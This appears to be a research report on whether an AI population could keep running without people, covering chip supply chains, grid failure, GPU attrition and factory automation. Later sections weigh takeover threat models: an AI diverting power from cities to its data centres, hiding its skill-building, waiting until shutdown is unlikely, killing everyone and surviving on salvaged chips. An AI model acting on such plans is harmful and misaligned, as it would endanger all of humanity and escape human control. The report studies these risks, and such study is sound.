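Ellery wanted machines that could build things on the Moon. Vacuum tubes may be good enough for that, but they would not be good enough for an AI population. Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer he gives as an example, had 2,400 tubes, while a leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. A factory that gave up chips to achieve closure could make more factories, but not the computers that today's AI runs on.

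### The smallest self-sufficient industry

Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and the later proposals don't settle it. Metzger and colleagues noted that in the cheaper version of their plan, the industry levelled off at around 100 tons just before full closure, which they took as agreement with the 1980 study. Both figures depend on guesses about what each machine would weigh, and neither study traced the parts of a chip factory back to raw materials.

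The world economy is the only industrial system known to make all its own machines, and people work at every stage. A machine economy could surely be smaller, since it would not have to feed, house and entertain billions of people, but no one knows how much smaller.

The answer also depends on how much time the factory has. One lathe can do the work of ten given ten times as long, so a slow industry can be smaller than a fast one. Wear limits how slow and small it can be, because a factory has to replace its machines, and make the extra ones for a copy, before the old ones break down.

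## What it takes to make computer chips

The plans for factories on the Moon left open how to make modern computer chips. On Earth, thousands of companies make them together. The process starts with quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen.

### From quartz to a blank wafer

Furnaces heat quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 percent pure. Silicon this pure is good enough for alloys but far too impure for transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, because a few stray atoms change how silicon conducts. Chemical plants therefore turn the silicon into a liquid compound with hydrogen and chlorine, distil the liquid repeatedly and break it down on hot rods. The silicon that builds up on the rods contains less than about one foreign atom in a billion.

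A wafer, the thin disc on which a fab makes chips, must be a slice of a single crystal. Wafer makers melt the purified silicon at more than 1,400 °C, touch a small seed crystal to the surface and slowly pull out a cylinder. The crucible that holds the melt dissolves a little, so it must be extremely pure too. Most crucibles contain quartz from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. According to Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies*, the town supplies up to 90 percent of the world's ultra-pure quartz, and no other source matches it in purity, volume and ease of access. Saws then cut the cylinder into wafers, typically 300 millimetres across, and other machines polish them.

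### Printing the circuits

A fab builds up a chip in layers. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a thin film, such as metal or glass, and adds a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then uses light to project the layer's pattern from a plate called a mask onto the resist. A developer washes away the resist that the light has altered, and a reactive gas etches the uncovered film. For some layers, a machine also dopes the silicon by firing boron, phosphorus or arsenic atoms into it. After cleaning and polishing, the wafer is ready for the next layer.

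A leading chip needs dozens of rounds and roughly a thousand separate steps, which take about three months. Small failures add up over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps left a chip intact 99.9 percent of the time, the share of working chips would be

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

and nearly two-thirds of the chips would be scrap. At 99.99 percent per step, about 90 percent would work.

The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Inside these machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, which makes the tin give off the light. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, mirrors direct it through a vacuum to the wafer. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says the company has 5,100 suppliers in total and that some key components come from a single source. heise online's *Lithography systems*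 says ASML can raise its output only gradually because it depends on companies such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all kinds in 2025.

Ownership of the fabs is concentrated too. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took an estimated 69.9 percent of foundry sales in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Samsung came second, with about a tenth of TSMC's sales.

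A fab resembles a ribosome in that the same machines can make a different chip when given new masks. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. But ribosomes make their own parts, whereas a fab's lenses, pumps and chemicals come from other companies.

### From wafer to server

A finished wafer holds a few dozen large AI processors. A tester touches each one with fine needles to find those that work, and a saw cuts them apart. The working processors then go to packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS method, machines mount processors and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring, so data travels only a short distance. The memory comes from other fabs, which need much the same wafers, gases and lithography machines. After more tests, assemblers put the package on a circuit board with power converters, network chips and cooling, and the boards go into servers.

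| Step | Main inputs | Main machines | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifying silicon | Quartz, carbon, hydrogen chloride, electricity | Furnaces, distillation columns, deposition reactors | A handful of companies at the purity chips need |
| Making wafers | Purified silicon, quartz crucibles, argon | Crystal pullers, saws, polishers | Five main wafer suppliers to TSMC, and two companies at Spruce Pine for most crucible quartz |
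| Patterning | Masks, photoresist, laser gases or tin | Lithography machines | ASML alone for EUV, and mainly ASML, Canon and Nikon for deep ultraviolet |
| Coating, etching and doping | Metals, reactive gases, helium, ultra-pure water | Deposition chambers, etchers, ion implanters | A few large equipment makers, mostly American and Japanese, and five main gas suppliers to TSMC |
| Adding memory | Memory stacks, fine wiring layers | Bonding machines | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for nearly all of the memory in leading AI chips |
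| Testing | Needle cards, test programs | Automatic testers | Two leading companies, Advantest and Teradyne |

TSMC's supply of materials is less secure than its number of suppliers suggests. It lists five main suppliers each for chemicals, lithographic materials and polishing supplies, but one of the five may be the only maker of a particular resist or acid. Its three largest suppliers accounted for 55 percent of its purchases in 2025.

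### Why the chain loops back on itself

Chips control the laser and the position of the wafer in a lithography machine, and process its measurements. Etchers, crystal pullers and testers also contain chips, so fabs cannot expand without machines that depend on chips. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, equipment makers had trouble getting chips for the machines that fabs needed to increase production.

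Needing chips to make chips does not make self-replication impossible. Cells solve the same problem by inheriting ribosomes, and an industry can likewise keep going as long as it has enough working chips and machines to make the next ones. If it lost them all, it would have to rebuild from simpler tools. The first chipmakers started that way, cutting mask patterns by hand and running fabs without microchips.

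Fabs also need very steady power. In June 2019 a power cut of about 13 minutes at the memory fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for weeks. Power stations and the grid, in turn, use chips in their controls.

Some of the gases come from industries that seem unrelated to computers. Deep ultraviolet lithography, which fabs use for the coarser layers, gets its light from lasers filled with a gas mixture containing neon. According to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, the neon comes from steelworks. They need large amounts of oxygen, which they get by cooling air until its gases turn liquid one after another. Neon makes up only 0.0018 percent of the air, so it is worth capturing only at the largest of these plants. The chip industry used about 540 tons of neon in 2021, which would take more than 40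 million tons of air to produce even with perfect recovery.

Helium, which cools wafers during manufacture, comes mostly from natural gas. A machine economy would therefore need gas wells for helium and large air separation plants for neon, or a way to do without these gases. It could run an air separation plant for neon alone, without the rest of the steelworks, but that would be a poor use of energy if it had no use for the oxygen.

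### Shortages of neon, quartz and helium

Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odessa, were making 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon when Russia invaded in February 2022. CNN's *Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips, clouding outlook* (2022) reported that both had stopped production. Companies elsewhere would need nine months to two years to build up production. A chipmaker also has to check that gas from a new source is pure enough, which takes 3 to 18 months according to DeCarlo and Goodman.

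Neon prices in China rose tenfold in March 2022, according to SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time*. In South Korea, neon at one point cost 20 times as much as before, according to the trade publication TheElec. By 2023 the Korean price had fallen from 30 million won for 47 litres to 5 million. Korean chipmakers had switched to Chinese and local suppliers, and they needed less neon because demand for chips had dropped.

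The world's fabs kept running in 2022, partly because some chipmakers had built up stocks of neon and found other suppliers after an earlier price shock. Neon prices rose by more than 600 percent after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, when Ukraine supplied about 70 percent of chipmakers' neon. The 2022 episode is good evidence that the industry can replace half of its supply of a gas within a year or so, though weak demand made this easier.

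The interruption to quartz supply was shorter. On 26 September 2024, Sibelco and the Quartz Corporation, the two quartz companies at Spruce Pine, stopped work as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm brought down power lines, blocked roads and railways and cut off mobile phone service. Sibelco restarted production and shipments two weeks later, on 10 October, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*. The company said it was still working back up to full capacity.

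Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* explains why this took so little time. The plant had only minor damage, its stock of finished quartz was intact, and its urgent need was power. Wafer makers therefore didn't have to find out whether they could manage with quartz from elsewhere. The hurricane showed how much depends on one small town, but not what would happen if the town's quartz were gone for a year.

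A helium shortage in 2026 was a harder test. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the gas complex in Qatar that produces about a third of the world's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. The operator declared force majeure on 2 March, which released it from its delivery contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Taiwan was badly exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, even though the neon shortage during those years had shown the danger of such dependence.

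Chipmakers can't easily replace helium. In CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, the president of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a chip factory use helium and says everything would shut down without it. A physicist in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) says neon could do some of the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

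Yet after ten weeks, the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, May 2026). TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, so it needs to buy only the remainder. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

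The helium shortage had not ended by autumn. CBS News reported that spot prices had tripled and that one of Polar's three suppliers was rationing helium. Qatar expected full repairs to take at least three years, although a consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) thought the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait reopened. In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down.

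Some of this resilience may have come from other users getting less helium. Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, as IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* points out, so a fab can afford a price that a university cannot. A Chicago laboratory that cools its magnets with helium could get only half as much from its usual supplier as the year before, and had to consider which machines to give up.

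Hutcheson gives much of the credit to the industry's supply-chain managers, who had stocks, rival suppliers and recycling equipment to work with. A machine economy small enough to grow from a seed would have far fewer backups, perhaps only one source of neon and one quartz mine. Adding spares would make the seed larger.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

A fab also needs people who know how to run it. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, which they have not written down. Lee said that thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid one problem. Because making a chip takes a thousand steps in a row, a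 few wrong settings could ruin nearly every chip.

An essay from the research group AI Impacts similarly argues that engineers pass on much of their chipmaking knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy. On this view, good robot hands would not supply the knowledge, because most people have good hands and still have to learn each skill. An AI that wanted to be sure it could replace the engineers would have to practise on the real work, where people would be likely to notice.

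The industry's own accounts support part of this. ASML writes that engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce, that it usually cannot hire them from other industries, and that they take longer to train as its machines become more complex. TSMC sends its experts to suppliers' factories to give hands-on training, which suggests that manuals are not enough. But TSMC also says it is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures in software, which gradually reduces the knowledge that only its workers have.

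Cotra replied to Lee that companies would already have trained AI on the fab workers' tacit knowledge, because automating that work would be profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee was not sure that automating the workers would pay so well. It would save their salaries, but he doubted that a fab would run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. Collier, the moderator, pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI on the many obscure jobs further up the supply chain, such as making a particular component for a supplier's supplier. Cotra expects general-purpose robots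 to do those jobs, so her argument relies more on general ability for the suppliers than for the fabs.

TSMC's factory in Arizona is a partial test of how fast the knowledge can be transferred. The company announced the factory in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. In the end production began in late 2024, and TSMC said that the yield, the share of chips that work, was comparable to the yield in Taiwan. Transferring the know-how was hard, but it took years, not decades. The test is only partial because the people who had the know-how were there to teach it, and in Lee's thought experiment they are gone.

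The history of Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is closer to his case. Around 2000 the US government needed to make it again, but few records survived from the 1980s and almost all the experts had left. Restoring production, which included building a new plant, took most of a decade. Engineers eventually traced some of the trouble to an impurity in the original ingredients that nobody had realised was important. A fab depends on many materials and settings, any of which could be important in a way nobody has recognised. But fabs keep far better records than the makers of Fogbank did, and a large AI population could investigate many problems at once.

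Lee's "decades" is a guess, and the Arizona and Fogbank cases aren't enough to confirm it. The time needed also depends on when the people disappear. If AI systems had been running the fabs for years, most of the know-how would remain. If they had only read about fabs, they would have to experiment, and each attempt at a full process takes months, however fast they think. They could learn faster by testing a few steps at a time.

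### Falling back on older chips

An AI population that could not make the latest chips might make older ones. TSMC's largest fabs still offer 130-nanometre processes, which date back to about 2001 and are named after a length that once described their smallest features. Intel used a 130-nanometre process to make its 2002 Pentium 4 processor, which has 55 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. Matching that number would take about 1,450 Pentium 4 chips, which would fill about three wafers.

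Chips from the 28-nanometre generation, which fabs make without EUV machines, are a more practical choice. One of them, Nvidia's Titan X of 2015, performs about 6.6 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations a second and uses 250 watts, while the H100 performs about 67 trillion and uses 700 watts. Ten Titan X chips would do the same arithmetic as one H100 using about 2,500 watts, or 3.6 times the power. The energy needed rises quickly with older chips. Nvidia's 90-nanometre GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 needs about 30 to 40 times as much as the H100 for the same arithmetic.

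These figures leave out the H100's special circuits for the low-precision multiplication that neural networks use, which make it about 15 times faster at that work. A designer could put similar circuits on an older chip, as Google did with its first AI processor, a 28-nanometre design. Spreading a model over ten times as many chips would take extra energy and time, because more data would have to move between them. But 28-nanometre chips could run today's kind of AI, using several times as much power.

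Older chips need fewer masks, but they still require many of the same materials and machines. By rough industry counts, a leading process needs about 80 masks, a 28-nanometre process 40 to 50, and a 130-nanometre process perhaps 30. All three need single-crystal wafers, photoresist, etching gases, doping machines and clean rooms. Even the 130-nanometre process uses lasers that contain neon. To avoid these lasers, a fab would have to go back to the mercury lamps that the industry relied on until the mid-1990s.

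Still, the steps that do disappear include some of the hardest. Without EUV, a fab no longer depends on ASML alone, since Canon and Nikon also make deep ultraviolet machines. A shorter process also leaves fewer chances for error. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, cutting 1,000 steps to 500 would raise the share of working chips from 37 to 61 percent. An AI population learning to make chips could therefore start with old designs, use those chips to control its machines, and work up to better ones. Until then, the AIs themselves would have to run on the chips they already had.

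## How long computers would run without people

An AI population that lost its human workers would have to keep its existing chips running until it could make new ones. If everyone on Earth stopped work at once, and nobody had prepared robots to take over, the electricity would fail long before the chips wore out.

### The first few days

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls make the fastest corrections, but people do much of the other work. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) explains how control-room operators watch the load and work with field crews to restore power after faults.

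Nobody has tested how long a national grid would last unattended. SDStaff Una made some estimates in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, an answer to a reader's joke. Una, an engineer, had spent many months in power-plant control rooms and asked other experts, but the numbers are informed guesses.

Coal plants need the most attention. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply or a little more. Operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. All power plants would keep running much longer if someone stayed to operate them.

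| Type of plant | With nobody in the control room | With operators but no deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | 45 to 60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | One to three days, until the pipeline loses pressure | As long as someone maintains the wells and pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until it needs refuelling |
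| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

The grid as a whole would probably fail before its most reliable plants, because each plant that shuts down strains the others. In August 2003 more than 265 North American power plants shut down within a few hours while operators tried to contain the failure. In April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds with their operators on duty. SDStaff Una guesses that if no one were running the grid, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada would be without power within a day.

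That guess was made when coal supplied 51 percent of US electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth and natural gas about two-fifths. Gas turbines need less attention than coal plants, and SDStaff Una had worked at a plant where they ran almost unattended for three days at a time. Today's grid might therefore last somewhat longer, but the gas pipelines would still lose pressure within days.

When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre running until its diesel generators start. According to Practical Engineering (2022), the generators have enough fuel for somewhat more than 24 to 48 hours. Most telecommunications sites have only batteries, which last four to eight hours, so data centres would soon have trouble reaching each other or any robots they controlled remotely.

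The generators also have to power the cooling. A single rack of the latest AI servers can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, and it would overheat within minutes if the pumps stopped. Processors slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure would stop the AI but probably leave most of the chips intact.

The AI's weights would still be on the drives when the last generator ran out of fuel. The AI could start again if the power came back, but it could not restore power while it was shut down.

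Restarting a dead grid is hard even for people. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with blackstart generators, which can start without the grid. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, some hydroelectric plants can start this way in five to ten minutes, while certain turbines take hours. Automatic blackstart would probably be more reliable than manual operation, but cautious grid companies have installed little of the equipment. Engineers also need a communications network to coordinate the restart, and that network needs power from the grid. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021) warns that backup diesel generators would begin to malfunction or run out of fuel during a long restart, which could take days or weeks after a cyberattack.

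### If an AI ran the power stations

An AI that had time to prepare would run the control rooms itself. Answering alarms and adjusting a plant's output is mostly information work, which an AI could do if it had access to the controls. It could also cut off power to the cities and send it to its data centres. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough idea of how long the plants would then last, although SDStaff Una had in mind human operators, who can also do physical work such as freeing a stuck valve.

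Fuel and repairs would then limit how long computers could run. A data centre supplied by a nearby hydroelectric dam would run longest, since rain refills the reservoir, but it would lose power if a transformer burned out and no machine could replace it. Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines, so they don't need the grid, but they still depend on gas delivered by pipeline.

So the first few days are seriously dangerous mainly for an AI that loses its operators without warning. An AI that controlled the right power plants might keep some data centres powered for months or years. It would then have to deal with failures of the computers themselves.

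### A failure is not always a dead chip

Most published failure rates for AI hardware count interruptions to training, which makes them look alarming. Thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) train a model in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all without permanently damaging anything.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which the same hardware can carry on from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, which found that restarts could resolve 73 percent.

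Some of the remaining failures don't involve dead parts either. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists the error codes that Nvidia's GPUs produce and the remedy for each. After a contained memory error, restarting the program is enough. A fault in the links between GPUs requires resetting the GPU, and a GPU that has lost contact with its server requires rebooting the whole server. An AI could often do all of this through software, without technicians.

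Someone or something still has to notice the fault. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. One memory error persisted for 17 days because there was no monitoring to prompt a reset. Another fault took 23 hours to clear because the server had to finish its other jobs before rebooting. Even so, each GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time on average.

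Some faulty chips keep running and give wrong answers. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. An unattended AI would have to check its own calculations, for instance by running the same job on two machines and comparing the results.

### How many chips die each year

Lablup, a South Korean company, helped run a cluster of 504 new Nvidia B200 GPUs in late 2025. It recorded 17 failure events in 55 days, or about 22 a year for every 100 GPUs. But its report describes only one GPU replacement, made after the server could no longer detect the GPU. That corresponds to replacing 1.3 percent of the GPUs a year, though with a single case the true rate could be anything from well below 0.1 percent to about 7 percent.

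Data from larger clusters give better statistics but seldom distinguish dead chips from recoverable ones. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), GPU faults caused 30.1 percent of these interruptions and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 17.2 percent. These add up to about 198 failures, or 8 a year for every 100 GPUs. The often-quoted loss rate of 9 percent a year comes from the same training run and treats every such failure as a dead GPU, which is probably too pessimistic.

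A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused just under a third of them, or about 3 a year per 100 GPUs. However, Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times the rate per GPU. With the same mix of causes, GPU and memory faults would occur about 9 times a year per 100 GPUs.

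These figures are still counts of interruptions, and one bad machine can cause several. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A ByteDance system described in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about four per GPU. Training still made useful progress 97 percent of the time, so almost none of those failures can have been dead chips.

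Other evidence suggests that computers would fail sooner. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, half the machines would fail in one to three years if nobody repaired them. A failed machine may still contain seven good GPUs, though, and a robot that could swap parts between servers would save most of the good GPUs.

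Failures often come from a few recurring problems or unreliable machines. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by dealing with recurring problems. Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the engineers kept them out of large training runs. An AI could do the same, but each machine it excluded would leave it with fewer to use.

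These recent clusters are all too new to show how their GPUs will wear out, but Titan, an American supercomputer, ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of its older GPUs, of which 4,220 failed, many after around three and a half years. Earlier work had linked both main types of failure to bad resistors on the circuit boards, and these failures often led to the GPU being replaced. A resistor is a far simpler part than a processor, so a machine that could solder might have repaired many of these GPUs.

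Temperature also seems to affect how long chips last. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of Titan, found that GPUs at the top of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom, and earlier work had linked their reliability to how well heat escaped. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have good reason to run the ones it had cooler and more slowly than a company does.

### The attrition arithmetic

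If a fraction p of the chips dies each year and nothing replaces them, the share left after t years is

(1 − p)^t

and half are gone after

t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

years. At 9 percent a year, this is about 7 years. At 1 percent, it is about 69.

| Chips lost each year | Half are gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 years | 90 percent | 74 percent |
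| 3 percent | 23 years | 74 percent | 40 percent |
| 9 percent | 7 years | 39 percent | 6 percent |

How bad this is depends on how long restarting chip production would take. TSMC took about four years to set up its factory in Arizona with its own experts, and Lee thought people might well need decades if all the industry's workers had vanished. If restarting took ten years, even the worst rate in the table would leave more than a third of the chips. If it took thirty, the AI population would have lost most of its computing power at a loss rate of 9 percent a year, but only a quarter at 1 percent.

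An AI population that needed fewer chips would have more time to rebuild. At a loss of 9 percent a year, 99 percent of the chips would be gone after 49 years, so a population that needed only a hundredth of today's stock could keep running through even a slow rebuilding effort. It could also keep spare chips switched off, which should prevent most of the wear from heat and use.

But the formula assumes a constant failure rate. The failures on Titan were clustered in time, and if a whole generation of chips shared a similar weakness, many could fail within a year or two. A chip also depends on its server's fans, pumps, power supplies and batteries, many of which wear out sooner than a well-cooled processor. Typically 1 or 2 percent of hard drives fail each year, but this matters less because an AI can keep copies of its weights on many drives.

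AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of about five to seven years, which is close to their half-life if 9 percent fail each year. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An AI that could not get newer chips would keep using the old ones until they broke.

### Whether an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself

The AI Impacts essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) argues that both sides can lose a conflict between humans and AI. An AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would also kill the people it depends on to run the grid, replace broken parts and make GPUs. The essay is a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing to a much more capable AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

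An AI that needed practice at these jobs but feared being noticed could instead persuade or force the workers to help until it had learned their skills. It would then need the cooperation of a great many people across the world, which, according to the essay, would be harder to get than that of a chosen few.

The essay also considers an AI that does not care whether it survives. The essay's argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, which must survive to keep pursuing them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. The essay grants that some people commit murder-suicide, so an AI might too.

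The first premise, that AI depends on people, is well supported for today's AI. The evidence on tacit knowledge partly supports the claim that an AI would need practice. The claim that people would notice the practice is weaker, because the AI may not have to practise in secret. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems to run fabs and power plants because it is profitable. If they do, people will see the practice and pay for it. Nobody has tested whether a future AI would value its own survival enough to wait.

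A team of three at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a related conclusion in 2025. Led by Michael Vermeer, they studied whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered diseases or global heating. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things the AI would need. The first three are the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. The fourth, in The Sociable's wording, is the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers".

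Vermeer includes the last condition because he thinks extinction would take follow-up work after society had begun to collapse. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. If its power failed in the first week, it could not kill the survivors. Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four abilities, but he considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all of them. The last condition applies only to extinction, since an AI that could not keep running without people might still kill most of them before its power ran out.

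### Living on salvage

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay complains that it lists the AI's problems without trying to solve them as the AI would, and so misses some obvious partial remedies. One is for the AI to use what people left behind while it slowly rebuilds industry.

Suppose everyone is dead and one AI, as capable as a brilliant human scientist, runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel. The AI controls two robots by radio. The robots search nearby houses for more chips and panels, and each working set can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other. Homes and data centres contain an enormous number of GPUs, and the growing population of AIs would take good care of them. With no human rivals, the AIs could spend decades learning to make chips.

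A grid collapse would not stop this AI, because it does not use the grid. Rooftop panels commonly last 25 to 30 years. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrician can keep them running with batteries and some rewiring. The AI would need to replace the batteries more often than the panels.

Nobody knows whether an AI that capable could run on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 13 Nvidia H100s. At full power, these would use nearly 220 kilowatt-hours a day, while a 400-watt panel in a sunny place supplies about two. The AI would therefore need more than 100 panels, plus enough batteries for the night. Robots could find that many panels on a handful of roofs, but the panels and batteries would have to be working from the start. If each robot needed many chips, a growing population of robots might use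 up the chips it could find before it was large enough to build a chip industry. The scenario becomes easier if future AI needs far less hardware.

The Titan data suggest that better cooling helps chips last longer, and a supply of salvaged chips would last for generations if it lost 1 percent a year. But no one has yet run today's AI chips for decades, so any claim that they would last that long is a guess.

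Rebuilding chip production might also be easier than today's industry suggests, because companies design their supply chains for low cost and high output. An AI with plenty of time could, for example, draw circuits directly onto the silicon with an electron beam. This is far slower than using ASML's EUV machines, but the equipment is much simpler and can make finer patterns. Mask makers already use electron beams, but nobody has built a whole chip industry around them, and the wafers would still need purified silicon, etching gases and doping.

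The scenario also assumes that two robots can make a third that works well enough to help make a fourth. Each robot built from scrap might be clumsier and less reliable than the last, and the work would wear out the original pair. A thousand robots left in a warehouse would give the AI a much better start, because a few accidents would not end the attempt.

Even if such an attempt could succeed, AI Impacts' argument implies that an AI with long-term goals would still have a reason to wait. Living on salvage would be risky, and the AI's chances would improve as companies built more robots and automated more factories. Waiting would also be risky, because people might discover the AI's plans and shut it down, or a rival AI might act first.

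## Whether robots can replace the people who keep industry running

An AI that waited for companies to build more robots would benefit from waiting only if those robots could do the jobs people now do in industry. Engineers have been trying to run factories without people for half a century. In September 1980 the Japanese company FANUC, which makes industrial robots and the electronics that control machine tools, announced a factory near Lake Yamanaka where robots would build other robots.

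Freitas and Zachary describe FANUC's plan for a factory that would make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. Five years later it would make $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce that an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. They also describe a group of six computer-controlled machine tools at the American company Ingersoll-Rand, which could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each shift, while ordinary machines would have needed about 30 operators. Automation of this kind could replace roughly nine in ten workers, but the factories would still need some operators and supervisors.

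### What people still do in automated factories

FANUC can now make up to 11,000 robots a month. At its Tsukuba plant, which opened in 2018, robots pick raw parts out of bins, load them into machine tools and file off the rough edges. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping, so it can run unattended for long periods. Modern Machine Shop's *FANUC Announces Production Of 750,000th Robot* describes FANUC's factories as "fully automated", but FANUC's own *Tsukuba Machining Factory* says that visual inspection and the inspection of screws are still difficult to automate.

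Some of the company's other plants are more automated. At one, machines handle motor parts from when the metal arrives to when the finished part ships. Elsewhere, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, machining continues without staff through nights and weekends, but people work alongside robots to assemble heavy parts and drilling-machine spindles. The easiest work to automate seems to be repeating the same operation on the same part thousands of times. FANUC still expects to need people in new factories. In March 2026, FANUC America (2026) announced a $90 million building in Michigan for making robots, which it expects to add 225 jobs.

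Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, is trying to automate less predictable work. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that a new Yaskawa factory, in full operation since July 2026, uses robots that can plan their own movements from broad instructions. The robots try again after a failure, which raised their success rate at fastening screws from 99 percent to more than 99.9 percent. On a line that fastens 1,000 screws a shift, that would cut failures from ten to less than one. Someone still has to deal with the remaining failures, but one person could now look after ten times as many robots.

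According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), about 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Manufacturers worldwide average 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about 66 employees for every robot. South Korea, which has the highest density, still has more than nine manufacturing employees per robot.

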